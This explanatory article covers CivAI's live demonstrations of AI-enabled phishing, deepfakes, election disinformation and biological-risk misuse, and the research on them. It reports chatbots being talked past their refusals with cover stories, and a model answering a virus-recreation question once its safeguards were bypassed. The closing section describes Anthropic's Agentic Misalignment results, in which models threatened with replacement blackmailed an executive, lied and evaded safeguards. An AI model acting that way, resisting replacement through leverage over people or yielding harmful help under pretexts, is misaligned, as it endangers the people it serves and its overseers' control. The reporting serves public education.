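# Lucas Hansen of CivAI and the use of live demonstrations to explain AI risks

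## Lucas Hansen, CivAI and the demonstration of a personalised attack

Lucas Hansen is a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who co-founded the Civic AI Security Program (CivAI), a nonprofit that teaches people about artificial intelligence through live demonstrations. He had earlier co-founded Qualia, a real estate software company, where he met Siddharth Hiregowdara, who worked in product management and engineering. Both had long expected AI to matter a great deal. In Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, Hansen said the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 moved them to act, calling it "a wake-up call". They started CivAI in Berkeley, California, in 2023.

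CivAI makes software for live demonstrations, which an audience watches or uses while the AI produces its output. Most of them run on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. The founders at first had a fairly narrow audience in mind. When CivAI announced in *AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2024) that it had joined a US government effort to develop standards for AI, the nonprofit described its mission as helping state and local governments protect themselves. It now aims at the general public and says it has given more than 100 briefings to government bodies and civil society groups. Its audiences have included federal standards officials, police from the Washington area and AARP, the association for older Americans. Fast Forward, which runs a jobs board, lists CivAI as having one to ten employees and offering public demonstrations for anyone and private ones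 for policymakers on subjects such as bioweapons.

Hansen's current role at CivAI is unclear. In November 2025 WGCU, a Florida public radio station, introduced him as CivAI's co-founder in *Chatbots contributing to what's being called AI Psychosis?* (2025). In December 2026 CivAI's leadership page named Hiregowdara as chief executive, along with a chief of staff and a head of research, but did not list Hansen. He may still have a role outside the management team. Colleagues also write for CivAI now, so a CivAI statement from 2026 isn't necessarily Hansen's. For example, program manager Connor Heaton wrote about cyber threats to city governments for the National League of Cities (Heaton (2026), in *AI in Local Government*).

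### A reporter as the target

In February 2024 Hansen and Hiregowdara demonstrated AI-powered cyberattacks to Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter at the American financial news site TheStreet, using him as the victim. The Hermiston Herald, an Oregon newspaper, also ran his account, as *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024). Krietzberg had covered AI for months and wrote that none of the information was new to him.

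The session began with phishing, the practice of posing as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. Phishing written for one particular target is usually called spear phishing. The software received only one piece of information about Krietzberg, the address of his LinkedIn profile. Hansen selected the topic, a subpoena concerning a co-worker, and about 30 seconds later the software had produced a 300-word email in plausible legal language. It named a real colleague from Krietzberg's LinkedIn network. Krietzberg noticed that the email lacked the grammatical errors that for years had given such messages away.

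Under the email's signature was a link to the supposed sender's LinkedIn profile, which led to an imitation of LinkedIn built to collect usernames and passwords. The email itself did not ask for a password. The attack was aimed at fairly careful readers, who check who is writing before they reply. A criminal would gain one working login and possibly several more because, as Hansen pointed out, people often reuse passwords. This is social engineering, which means getting into systems or accounts by deceiving people instead of breaking software. The software supplied the prose and the colleague's name, but a human chose the pretext, which is a large part of what makes a message like this convincing.

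The demonstration then moved on to deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Within seconds, the software used a single five-year-old profile photo to make pictures of Krietzberg at a piano, receiving his high school diploma, and dressed as an elf from *The Lord of the Rings*. A short prompt then put him behind bars in an orange jumpsuit, and others showed him holding a gun and kicking a cat. He found the pictures "passable" but somewhat off. They would not have fooled someone who looked closely, but an image meant to humiliate or blackmail someone may not need to. Hansen worried more about private people than celebrities. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had just made the news, but he expected much of the harm to come from "the deepfake of whatever random woman that you know".

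For the third part, Hansen copied in a 2022 YouTube video of Krietzberg interviewing a band. Voice cloning produces new speech in a real person's voice from a recording, and here it took about a minute. Krietzberg called the result passable, but the others on the call thought it was remarkably close to his real voice. Krietzberg was frightened that someone could use the clone to phone his family and ask for money or information.

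In the last step, a four-word prompt produced, within seconds, a fake news article in the style of the New York Times reporting that Krietzberg had won a triathlon. The article also mentioned rumours that he had taken performance-enhancing drugs, a detail nobody had requested. Like the pictures, it was unconvincing on closer inspection. An attacker could use such a fake to smear someone or to spread a false alarm under a trusted name, and Hansen mentioned posts that would keep voters at home on election day.

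Krietzberg knew throughout that everything on the screen was fake, and the people who had built the software were on the call explaining it. The session therefore doesn't show how often the output would fool someone who had not been warned. It is still good evidence of how little material an attacker needs and how fast the software produces its output.

### Speed, scale and specificity

Hansen's summary was that AI gives criminals' attacks more speed, scale and specificity, and lowers the "bar for how much they need to know" to commit fraud. Without AI, a fraudster must either send one vague message to a million people or spend an hour or so on each victim, studying them and writing something they will believe. If software does the studying and the writing, the number of convincing messages he can send no longer depends on how many hours he has.

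Hiregowdara added that CivAI had invented nothing. "We haven't trained any models," he told Krietzberg; the founders had combined publicly available ones behind a single interface. He regarded their availability as part of the problem. This fairly answers the suspicion that a specialist lab was showing off something criminals couldn't get, but it slightly weakens the claim about skill. Two experienced engineers combined the models, and a would-be fraudster without their training would have had to do the same himself or find someone who had. CivAI evidently thinks the package has some value to the wrong people, because it keeps these demonstrations private and shows them only to organisations it approves, "to prevent any possibility of misuse", as it writes in *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats*.

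### How well AI-written phishing works

Researchers can test most of Hansen's claim by sending phishing emails to people and counting clicks. When Krietzberg sat for the demonstration, such tests showed that AI-written emails drew far fewer clicks than those designed by skilled people. Heiding and Park (2024), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 112 participants. Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 19–28% of recipients. Emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, drew clicks from 30–44%, and emails that people designed with the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts, drew clicks from 69–79%.

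By the end of that year the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their software searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and wrote an email to match. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Of the people sent generic phishing emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a human could correct. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same rates.

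People often take this result to mean that AI now equals expert phishers. I̶t̶ The design doesn't quite support that.

Each group had only about 25 members, so a rate of 54% has an uncertainty range of roughly 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join research projects, while the software wrote a separate one for each recipient. The experiment therefore compared a good group email with tailored ones, and did not test what experts would achieve if they tailored theirs too.

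Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) answered that with a much larger trial in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They worked with a university that was running phishing awareness training and sent emails to 7,741 people. Given only an email address, their software read the top five search results for it, built a short profile and wrote a message. It did all this with open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) on the researchers' own machines. Generic emails succeeded 3.9% of the time, with no real difference between those written by a human and those written by an AI. The success rate rose to 10.0% when the AI personalised the emails and 24.2% when humans personalised them by hand.

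So fluent prose, which struck Krietzberg in the subpoena email, seems to add little by itself. Specificity raises the click rate, as Hansen claimed, and people still supply it better than these models did. Czybik and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they used no commercial models or elaborate prompting, and they expect better models to do better. That probably explains some of the gap between their 10% and the earlier 54%. The rest may be due to the participants, since the earlier study's 101 volunteers had just told researchers their field of study and were expecting mail. People with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most, which suggests that a thin online presence offers little protection.

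Ratings of phishing emails show the same pattern as clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that AI had built from public social media data. Participants gave these emails an average realism score of 4.17, while another group gave a set of real phishing emails 3.77. The more personalised an AI-written email seemed to readers, the less suspicious they found it (a rank correlation of −0.49). However, these readers were judging emails in a study, and people may react differently when they open them on a busy morning.

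The case for automating phishing at scale rests on cost. Heiding and colleagues did their software's work by hand for four targets and took about 34 minutes per target; the software did it for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues reported a cost of three cents an email. In a very rough combination of the two studies, a person who spends 34 minutes per target and succeeds 24.2% of the time works for about two hours and twenty minutes per click, while the automated version costs about 30 cents per click. On those numbers, a criminal with many possible victims would choose the automated emails, even though they are less effective. None of these trials measured what happens after the click, when a victim still has to type in a password or send money.

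Reuters reporters tested the claim about skill in 2025 by asking six popular chatbots for help in defrauding older people, in an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. The chatbots mostly refused when the reporters stated the purpose openly, but complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story. The same request could fail in one session and succeed in another a few minutes later. Hansen told the reporters that developers struggle to prevent this because ordinary software follows its instructions, but "modern AI is more like training a dog", and nobody can be sure how it will behave after training. The reporters needed no programming and no special knowledge of fraud, and several of the chatbots also gave advice on running the campaign. This is stronger evidence that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs than anything in CivAI's demonstration, which engineers had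 prepared.

Fred Heiding, the Harvard researcher who led the earlier studies, then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of senior discounts he didn't need and couldn't say why. Heiding and the reporters had picked these emails as the most persuasive of several dozen, and they sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the test can't show that AI made the fraud more effective. Reuters compared the result with a figure of 5.8% from the security company Proofpoint, but I would not rely on that comparison because Proofpoint's figure covers simulated phishing at its clients' workplaces.

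 Proofpoint counted emails and Reuters counted people, each of whom had received several emails and so had several chances to click.

Three people who had escaped or been freed from forced labour in South-East Asian scam compounds told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. How much AI has added to fraud losses is much harder to establish. According to FBI data in the same investigation, Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, and their phishing complaints rose more than eightfold, but those figures cover fraud of every kind, and victims rarely know whether a person or an AI wrote the email. A researcher interviewed by Columbia Magazine thought AI had probably helped scammers get past spam filters, but he had found no sign of entirely new forms of trickery at the time of his study.

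Defenders can use the same models. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, it flagged 97.25% of them and no legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 15%. An office that lost one genuine email in seven would soon switch the filter off. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the university trial's authors work, recommends awareness training that includes personalised attacks, and security measures designed on the assumption that some accounts will be compromised anyway.

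### Images and voices since 2024

The click trials all used text. For faked faces and voices, the evidence is mostly single cases and expert reports. IBM's *Weaponizing reality* describes one of the most expensive cases, which became public around the time of Krietzberg's session. In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed a loss of about $25.6 million. An employee in Hong Kong had received an email asking for a "secret" transaction and was suspicious. He was then convinced by a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, whose faces and voices he recognised, and he made 15 transfers. Arup's chief digital information officer, Rob Greig, called the episode "technology-enhanced social engineering", since nobody had broken into the company's systems.

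CivAI's still pictures and one-minute voice clone were less advanced than that call, which criminals had already carried out. The demonstration showed what could be done cheaply at the time, and cheap tools have improved since. In December 2024, Brice (2024) reported in *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake* that Assaf Keren, the security chief of the software company Qualtrics, had spent $20 on a deepfake video of his company's president to warn the staff. The researcher in Columbia Magazine said that with free tools and a short clip from social media, he could make a video that looks and sounds almost exactly like someone, and could talk convincingly to that person's friends or co-workers in real time. To be fooled in Krietzberg's session, a stranger would have had to overlook a slightly wrong photograph. Someone who receives a call like the one the researcher describes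 has no such flaw to look for, and would have to check another way, such as by ringing back on a known number. These accounts give no rate for how often people are fooled in practice.

In mid-2024 CivAI announced a public web application called This Is Not You, and it now offers a public tool called the Deepfake Sandbox, which lets visitors create a deepfake of themselves in a few seconds. The phishing and voice demonstrations remained available only through a request form.

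## Demonstrations for the 2024 elections and briefings for legislators

The software that Hansen used on Krietzberg in February 2024 needed little change for that year's election campaign. In the election version, the fake news article was about a polling place, and the intended victims were a town's voters.

In August 2024 Hansen brought it to the office of Scripps News, an American television news service, and used it on the correspondent Liz Landers. The first part was much like Krietzberg's session, with compromising pictures of Landers and a copy of her voice made from 30 seconds of online video. After Landers told him she came from Tallahassee, Florida, Hansen produced a headline that appeared to come from a real local news outlet, about a shooter near the city's polling places. A post on what looked like the outlet's official Twitter account told residents that voting had been moved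 to the next day.

Anyone who believed the post would have missed the election. Hansen thought keeping people from voting was potentially a bigger threat than trying to win them over. He told Dwyer and Herndon (2024), in *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway*, that it is in some ways "easier than trying to get people to actually change their mind". A loyal voter may ignore a scandal about her candidate, but a false report of a closure only has to be believed for a day. He expected attackers to focus on swing voters in swing states, but he would not predict that they would try it in that election.

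As the vote approached, Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI* described a larger, private set of these tools that CivAI gave public officials. Officials could clone a voice, write a fake news story or draft a message announcing that a polling place had moved. When Hansen typed a prompt in Russian, the software wrote a fake, scandalous New York Times story in perfect English about the Governing writer. Noah Praetz, who once managed one of the country's largest election districts, found the language ability worrying. Election offices don't have the staff to watch for falsehoods in every language their voters speak, let alone answer them.

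Mundane fakes may be harder to stop than dramatic ones. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026) includes a fake tweet, apparently from a Virginia news outlet, telling voters that they must pay for parking at the polls. Police would probably be quick to deny a false report of a shooter, but, as CivAI points out, a parking notice in a small town might never prompt an official correction. Hansen's advice to ABC News, to distrust anything that seems impossible and makes you really angry, would not help voters spot it either, because few people would find a parking charge impossible. His other tips, such as counting fingers in pictures and listening for stutters in audio, were soon out of date. By February 2026, CivAI was warning that within a year people might not be able to tell from a video's content alone whether AI had made it, according to *Press*, the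 nonprofit's list of its media coverage.

### Officials and journalists as the audience

On 24 April 2024 Hansen and Hiregowdara demonstrated the software to Washington State's Public Disclosure Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance laws; the commission's *Minutes* (2024) list both men. Within minutes Hansen had made a picture of Governor Jay Inslee being booked into jail, audio in Inslee's voice and a New York Times article about his "crimes", according to Jefferies, in *Washington State Public Disclosure Commission discusses AI, money in politics*. He then translated the article into Russian in seconds. "This is not a technology happening tomorrow," he told the meeting. He expected such fakes to reach local leaders, even school board members. The *Minutes* also record a phishing demonstration in which the attacker impersonates someone like an elected official.

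A month later the commission approved rules on deepfakes in political advertising. The legislature had ordered the rules in a 2023 law, according to the commission's *Public Disclosure Commission approves rules for deepfakes in political ads* (2024), so they were not a result of the demonstration. That law lets a candidate sue the sponsor of a deepfake advertisement that carries no disclaimer. It would be of little use against a post like the Tallahassee one, which depicts no candidate and has no known sponsor.

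At the meeting, Jevin West, who directed the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, was most afraid that nobody would respond to a real event because the public had grown used to fakes. Greg Kimsey, the auditor who runs elections in Clark County, was concerned about deepfakes but more concerned about people who reject election results whatever the evidence. He dated that problem to 2016, several years before generative AI was widely available.

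Arizona combined the demonstration with practice exercises. The office of Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state, had already run a tabletop exercise for county officials, who talked through an invented crisis. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop* described it as the first election exercise to include deepfakes. On 9 May 2024 the office held another for journalists, who played the election officials of fictional counties.

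Hiregowdara, not Hansen, gave CivAI's demonstration that day, as MacDonald-Evoy (2024) reported in *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery*. Hiregowdara used the LinkedIn profile of Hank Stephenson, a reporter in the room, to create a story about fraud and a picture of Stephenson in an orange jumpsuit, with a New York Times watermark. Stephenson knew the technology better than most targets because his news site had recently published a deepfake of the politician Kari Lake as a warning. He told Stars and Stripes (2024) that he had expected the deepfake to be too bad to trick anyone but "was blown away".

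Each team in the exercise then had $30,000 to spend on precautions and six months until the election, with a month passing every few minutes. Messages kept arriving about new problems, such as a chatbot giving voters wrong information and a WhatsApp channel spreading falsehoods in Spanish. Another message was a voicemail in the voice of a state official, following up on an email that had asked for a username and password. MacDonald-Evoy's team thought the voice sounded off and decided to call the official to check. They had just seen several presentations on deepfakes, which probably helped. Praetz told Governing that in some exercises trainers had to play this trick a couple of times before participants asked whether a voice was real.

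Fontes's office also rehearsed a scenario very similar to Hansen's Tallahassee example, with a fake headline about shootings at polling places and a vote moved to 6 November. Still, Fontes warned the press and election officials against overreacting to AI and letting it "dominate the narrative".

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, a robocall used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary. The press quickly reported it, investigators found the political consultant responsible, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

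That may be weak evidence about smaller places, where fewer people are watching. Senator Mark Warner made this argument in *‘Congress is pathetic’* (Swenson, Merica and Burke, 2024). The reporters also interviewed Adrian Perkins, a former mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana. In 2022 a rival group ran an advertisement that put Perkins's face on an actor playing a schoolboy in trouble with the principal. The advertisement carried a label disclosing the technology, but Perkins had too little money and staff to answer it, and he believes it was one of many reasons he lost. There is no way to know how the race would have gone without it. Firms selling AI to campaigns told the reporters that most local use was minimal and was for chores such as drafting social media posts.

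In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, which the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI. The collection leaves out cases nobody noticed, and reporters might miss something as local as a false notice about one town's polling place. But the count does not support the idea that AI flooded the 2024 elections with a new kind of deception.

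Their point about cost also applies to CivAI's election demonstrations. Anyone with ordinary image-editing software could have forged the Tallahassee post. AI made the forgery faster and made it practical to forge a different post for every town, though the ability to forge many posts matters only if someone wants to attack many towns at once.

A simple fake can do as much damage as an elaborate one. Christopher Lucas, Soubhik Barari and Kevin Munger found that deepfake videos convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans of scandals that had never happened, but that fake headlines and audio recordings worked just as well, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. So CivAI was probably right to devote so much of its election material to plain text under a trusted name.

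West's fear also came true in a small way in August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had photographed it. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that the public had by then heard months of warnings about AI deception. CivAI's demonstrations were among those warnings. Teaching people that any picture could be fake helps politicians who want to deny real ones, but no evidence ties Trump's claim, or anyone's belief in it, to CivAI's work.

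In June 2025 the New York Times published "A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy", a report on election interference around the world. CivAI says it contributed a warning about AI's "pollution of the information ecosystem" and does not attribute the words to Hansen. The phrase describes a slower harm than the Tallahassee post would cause, one that builds up from many sources without any single fake having to change an election result.

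### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 AI fakes had become an ordinary campaign tool. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that attack ads putting candidates in invented situations were "everywhere". Some campaigns disclosed their use of AI, but only voluntarily. Elections researcher Thessalia Merivaki told Capital News Service, in *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), that deepfakes had been easy to detect and had not played a major role in earlier elections, but that "this is not the case anymore".

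CivAI's scenarios had mostly featured a hidden attacker, whereas many of these fakes came from the campaigns themselves. Jackson (2026) reported for NPR in July that candidates who embraced AI had mixed results. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Axios, in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that left and right both distrusted AI, so a candidate who uses it may face some of the backlash. Labels are a weak safeguard, since research suggests voters typically don't notice disclaimers in advertisements. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor said that even voters who recognise a fake may keep the feeling it gave them. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, still thought the main harm would come from people dismissing real material as fake, as West had feared two years earlier.

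Avatars were a newer development. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that hundreds of fake pro-Trump personalities had appeared on social media, and in May the news agency AFP described glamorous AI avatars promoting him ahead of the midterms. CivAI commented in both reports, and in AFP's report it called the wave "a glimpse into a future", but CivAI's list names no speaker for either comment. An avatar of an invented person misleads people about how many real supporters a cause has. It can do so without copying anyone's face or stating anything false, so fact-checking individual posts would not expose it.

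CivAI's own guidance had become more measured by then. In a February 2026 guide for election staff, CivAI, a laboratory at Arizona State University and the consultancy The Elections Group advised that AI was mainly magnifying existing threats, at least for the next election. Their best example of AI doing more than that was an operation that the AI company Anthropic had detected in 2025, in which people used its model Claude to write false political content and run more than 100 bot accounts that spread it. The reports on the midterms cited above were all written before the vote, so they are evidence of how common AI content had become, but not of how many votes it changed.

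### Sacramento and other official audiences

In May 2025, CivAI gave a presentation in Sacramento for staff of the California legislature. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Common Cause California sponsored it. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic assemblymember and technology entrepreneur on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, agreed to be the target of the demonstration. The staffers saw simulated phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and fake news articles, along with fake stories and tweets about threats closing polling stations on election day.

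Lowenthal told Pluribus News that the copies of his voice and image were "strikingly accurate". He called the session "more than educational" and said it was a wake-up call that showed regulation was falling far behind AI. That month, the US House was considering a tax bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Lowenthal already worked on technology policy and had volunteered for the role, so his reaction is weak evidence of how an indifferent or hostile legislator would respond.

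The founders had briefed a multistate group of legislators studying AI regulation, as well as Washington-area police and staff of NIST, the federal standards institute. Organisers of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 also featured the demonstration. Pluribus News reported that the founders testified before the Texas House select committee on AI. CivAI lists testimony to the Texas Senate, under a Dallas television report from September 2024 about a lawmaker's concern for jobs. There may have been two hearings, or one of these accounts may name the wrong chamber. Neither describes what the witnesses said.

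CivAI shared the tool with Michael Moore, the chief information security officer in Fontes's office, who provided it to election officials in all 15 Arizona counties and to three or four other secretary of state offices. He had noticed that the exercises surprised their audience, and he told The Cipher Brief, in *How 2024 battleground states are preparing for AI election threats*, that people "didn't understand how readily accessible" the technology was. To him, making the listener the target seemed to help. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he told Pluribus News, and he heard many more people say that they now really understood.

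Yet in October 2025 Moore told the Arizona Capitol Times, in *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025), that most leaders do not realise how easy realistic fakes are to make. Staff turnover may be part of the reason, because offices that lose people quickly have to repeat any training, however vivid. MacDonald-Evoy reported that about 98% of Arizonans would have a new election official in 2024, and that median experience in the 12 affected counties had fallen from ten years to about one.

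### Education without a bill

Hansen and Hiregowdara made it a rule not to pitch specific policies to lawmakers in these briefings. They described their aim as "foundational education". Hiregowdara said he hoped that whatever legislators did would reflect the technology as it actually was and not "some outdated impression of it".

The rule lets a state agency or a legislator of either party host the session without endorsing a bill. It also suits the material, because showing how easily someone can make a fake doesn't settle what the law should do about it. Lowenthal concluded that regulation was too slow. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that has tracked state deepfake laws, told Governing shortly before the 2024 election that training could do more at that point than new legislation. Scott Brennen, a technology policy researcher whom Jackson interviewed, thinks lawmakers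 should target deception whether it involves AI, Photoshop or an actor.

A briefing can still influence legislators without naming a bill. Legislators who watch one successful fake after another learn how easy they are to make, but not how often people use them or how well existing defences work. CivAI has also taken policy positions outside its briefings. Its press list includes a call for an independent AI regulator in October 2025 and an August 2026 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal arguing for policies on powerful open-weight models. Neither breaks the rule as Pluribus News described it, but a legislator who knows about them may no longer regard CivAI as neutral.

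### The surveillance demonstration

CivAI later turned from fakes to AI surveillance, which is dangerous because its output is true. On 1 September 2026 Politico published "Own a gun? Go to church? Do yoga? AI can find out in seconds", which CivAI lists as a feature on its work with lawmakers to raise awareness of the issue. The entry credits the organisation but names no presenter, so there is no basis for attributing this demonstration to Hansen.

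Don Bell of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The Center Square about a similar demonstration. His group and several others built it in two weeks from a basic AI model and a couple of subscriptions to data brokers, companies that package and sell personal information. A user could ask about a particular person at a Planned Parenthood clinic or a gun range and within seconds receive the person's home address, workplace, children's names and financial details. The software could also map everyone who had travelled to the clinic and show how long each had stayed. The Center Square's report doesn't mention CivAI, and this may have been separate software.

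Brokers already sold such data, but building profiles from it used to take a lot of money, people and time. Bell argued that AI makes most of that unnecessary, much as Hansen had argued about fraud. Bell did accompany his demonstration with a demand that Congress close the "data broker loophole", which lets federal agencies buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

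## Hansen's views on chatbots, catastrophic misuse and loss of control

In October 2025, Hansen published an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, "I Need a Chatbot That Won't Drive Me Crazy", about chatbot psychosis. This is an informal term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during long use of a chatbot. CivAI's demonstrations show AI making fraud, forgery and surveillance easier for people who intend harm, but chatbot psychosis can occur without anyone intending it.

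### Chatbot psychosis and liability

Hansen discussed the article as a guest on WGCU on 4 November 2025. According to the station, the article opens with a man who believed his 83-year-old mother was plotting to assassinate him. ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy, his instincts were sharp and his vigilance was fully justified. Soon afterwards, he killed his mother and then himself.

The article's subtitle blames "sycophantic" models, which flatter users and agree with them. CivAI sums up the argument as a "race to the bottom". People enjoy agreement and go back to a chatbot that offers it, so a company that makes its chatbot argue with users may lose them to a competitor. If that is right, good intentions at one company won't solve the problem. Hansen proposed making companies liable for harm their products cause when they have not taken adequate precautions.

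The accounts Jackson collected from an online support group are consistent with this. Members described hours of rambling conversation in which a chatbot kept affirming them, and one man who thought he was talking to a "digital god" said he got dopamine from every prompt. Most of the stories involved ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, but some involved Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so the problem is probably not one company's mistake. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 70,000 of every 100 million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Some of them would have shown the same signs without a chatbot.

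The main difficulty with Hansen's argument is that illness may lead to heavy chatbot use as well as the other way round. A study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, which Altitude Accelerator's *Impeding A Rising AI Psychosis Epidemic* describes, found that people at high risk of psychosis were 1.70 to 2.56 times more likely to use chatbots intensively. Clinicians who spoke to Fox News regard a chatbot as a possible contributing risk factor when delusions intensify during prolonged use. Some patients with no history of psychosis needed hospital treatment after forming false beliefs connected to their conversations with AI. Even this isn't conclusive, because a person who is becoming ill for the first time may well spend more time talking to a chatbot.

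A court answers a narrower question about one person and one product, and it may be able to read their conversations. In the case that opens Hansen's article, ChatGPT's replies are damning, but a court can't tell from them what the man would have done without them. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that by April 2026 chatbot makers faced lawsuits over suicide, psychosis, homicide and sexual exploitation, and predicted that plaintiffs would accuse companies of failing to warn users and of concealing data about the risks. It also argued that if anything controls these companies, it will be liability, because they spend fortunes avoiding regulation.

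Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues the opposite, warning that more liability would discourage companies from investing in systems that detect distress. Researchers have found that language models can detect some forms of distress that existing methods miss. The objection is strongest against a rule that punishes every bad outcome. Hansen would punish only companies that failed to take adequate precautions, and a system for detecting distress would presumably count as one.

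Hansen returned to WGCU on 24 December 2025 for *The concerning rise of “AI Psychosis”* (2025), where the station introduced him as CivAI's chief executive, the title Hiregowdara held a year later. According to CivAI's summary of the interview, media reports of AI psychosis had become more frequent, and many more cases might be going unreported. The increase in reports could also mean that journalists had started looking for such cases.

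### The biological-risk demonstration

Hansen has also warned about deliberate harm on a much larger scale than fraud. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) describes a private demonstration he gave to a States Newsroom reporter in August 2025. Hansen asked a commercial AI model, with its safeguards bypassed, how to recreate a known virus. Within seconds it produced an ordered plan based on public research papers. CivAI does not release the demonstration, to avoid giving anyone ideas for misuse.

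Hansen sees two ways AI could add to the danger. It could help design weapons worse than any that have existed, which he considers much less common, or it could make knowledge about existing viruses and toxins easier to find and follow. That knowledge is already in scientific journals, but an untrained person would have to work out which papers matter and what they leave out. He said models had become much better at filling such gaps within the previous year. He also thought it important that they can do so in many languages.

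CivAI estimates that the number of people able to recreate a virus of this kind with public tools rose from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025, and projects 1.5 million in 2028. Gross's article does not explain how CivAI reached these figures, and they depend heavily on what "able" means. A person with a good plan but no laboratory could not make a virus, and Hansen told Gross that many challenging steps remain, including access to laboratory equipment and rare materials.

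Krietzberg could hear that the cloned voice sounded like his. A reporter or legislator who watches the biological demonstration can see that the model gives an organised answer, but has no comparable way to judge whether the plan would work. Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, told Gross that an "ambitious high school student" with some of the right tools could now do what once took a doctorate. That claim goes well beyond what the demonstration can support. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, thinks that building and releasing a pandemic pathogen is still difficult and that few people have both the ability and the wish to cause mass casualties, though it expects the task to become easier as AI improves. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from a Washington think tank, also predicts that the barriers will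 fall faster.

Hansen is most worried about the few people who do want to kill strangers. He described nihilistic people who now turn to mass shootings because shootings are the precedent they find. He expects "a lot of copycats" after a first biological attack. This is a guess about motives, and he offered no data for it. But if the share of people who want to kill strangers stays the same while the number who know how rises sevenfold, the number who both want to and know how also rises about sevenfold.

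Paromita Pain, a media researcher at the University of Nevada, Reno, was more concerned about accidents caused by untrained people who mean no harm. Safeguards outside the AI model could help prevent both dangers. For example, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposes that companies that make DNA to order share data and screen for malicious customers.

### Models that blackmail

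CivAI's public demonstrations of model behaviour involve no human attacker. In *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, visitors watch an AI agent, a system that can act on its own as well as answer questions, handle email for an invented company. At 4:53 p.m. it reads that the new chief technology officer will wipe it at 5:00 and install a replacement. It then finds emails about his extramarital affair and blackmails him, though nobody has told it to harm anyone.

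The demonstration repeats an experiment from *Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic's researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send emails and read sensitive information. They then either threatened to replace the model or set the company on a course that conflicted with the model's goal. They counted a reply as blackmail only if a second AI model judged it to be blackmail and a text search also found a threat sent to the right address. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that models in these tests also evaded safeguards, lied and tried to steal corporate secrets.

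The researchers tried eight different goals, some opposed to each other, and found blackmail with every one. Many models resorted to blackmail even without a goal, which suggests that the threat of replacement was enough. Instructions not to cause harm reduced the behaviour but did not end it. An essay in Lawfare described nearly all the models as "willing" to resort to blackmail, spying or even murder if that kept them in operation.

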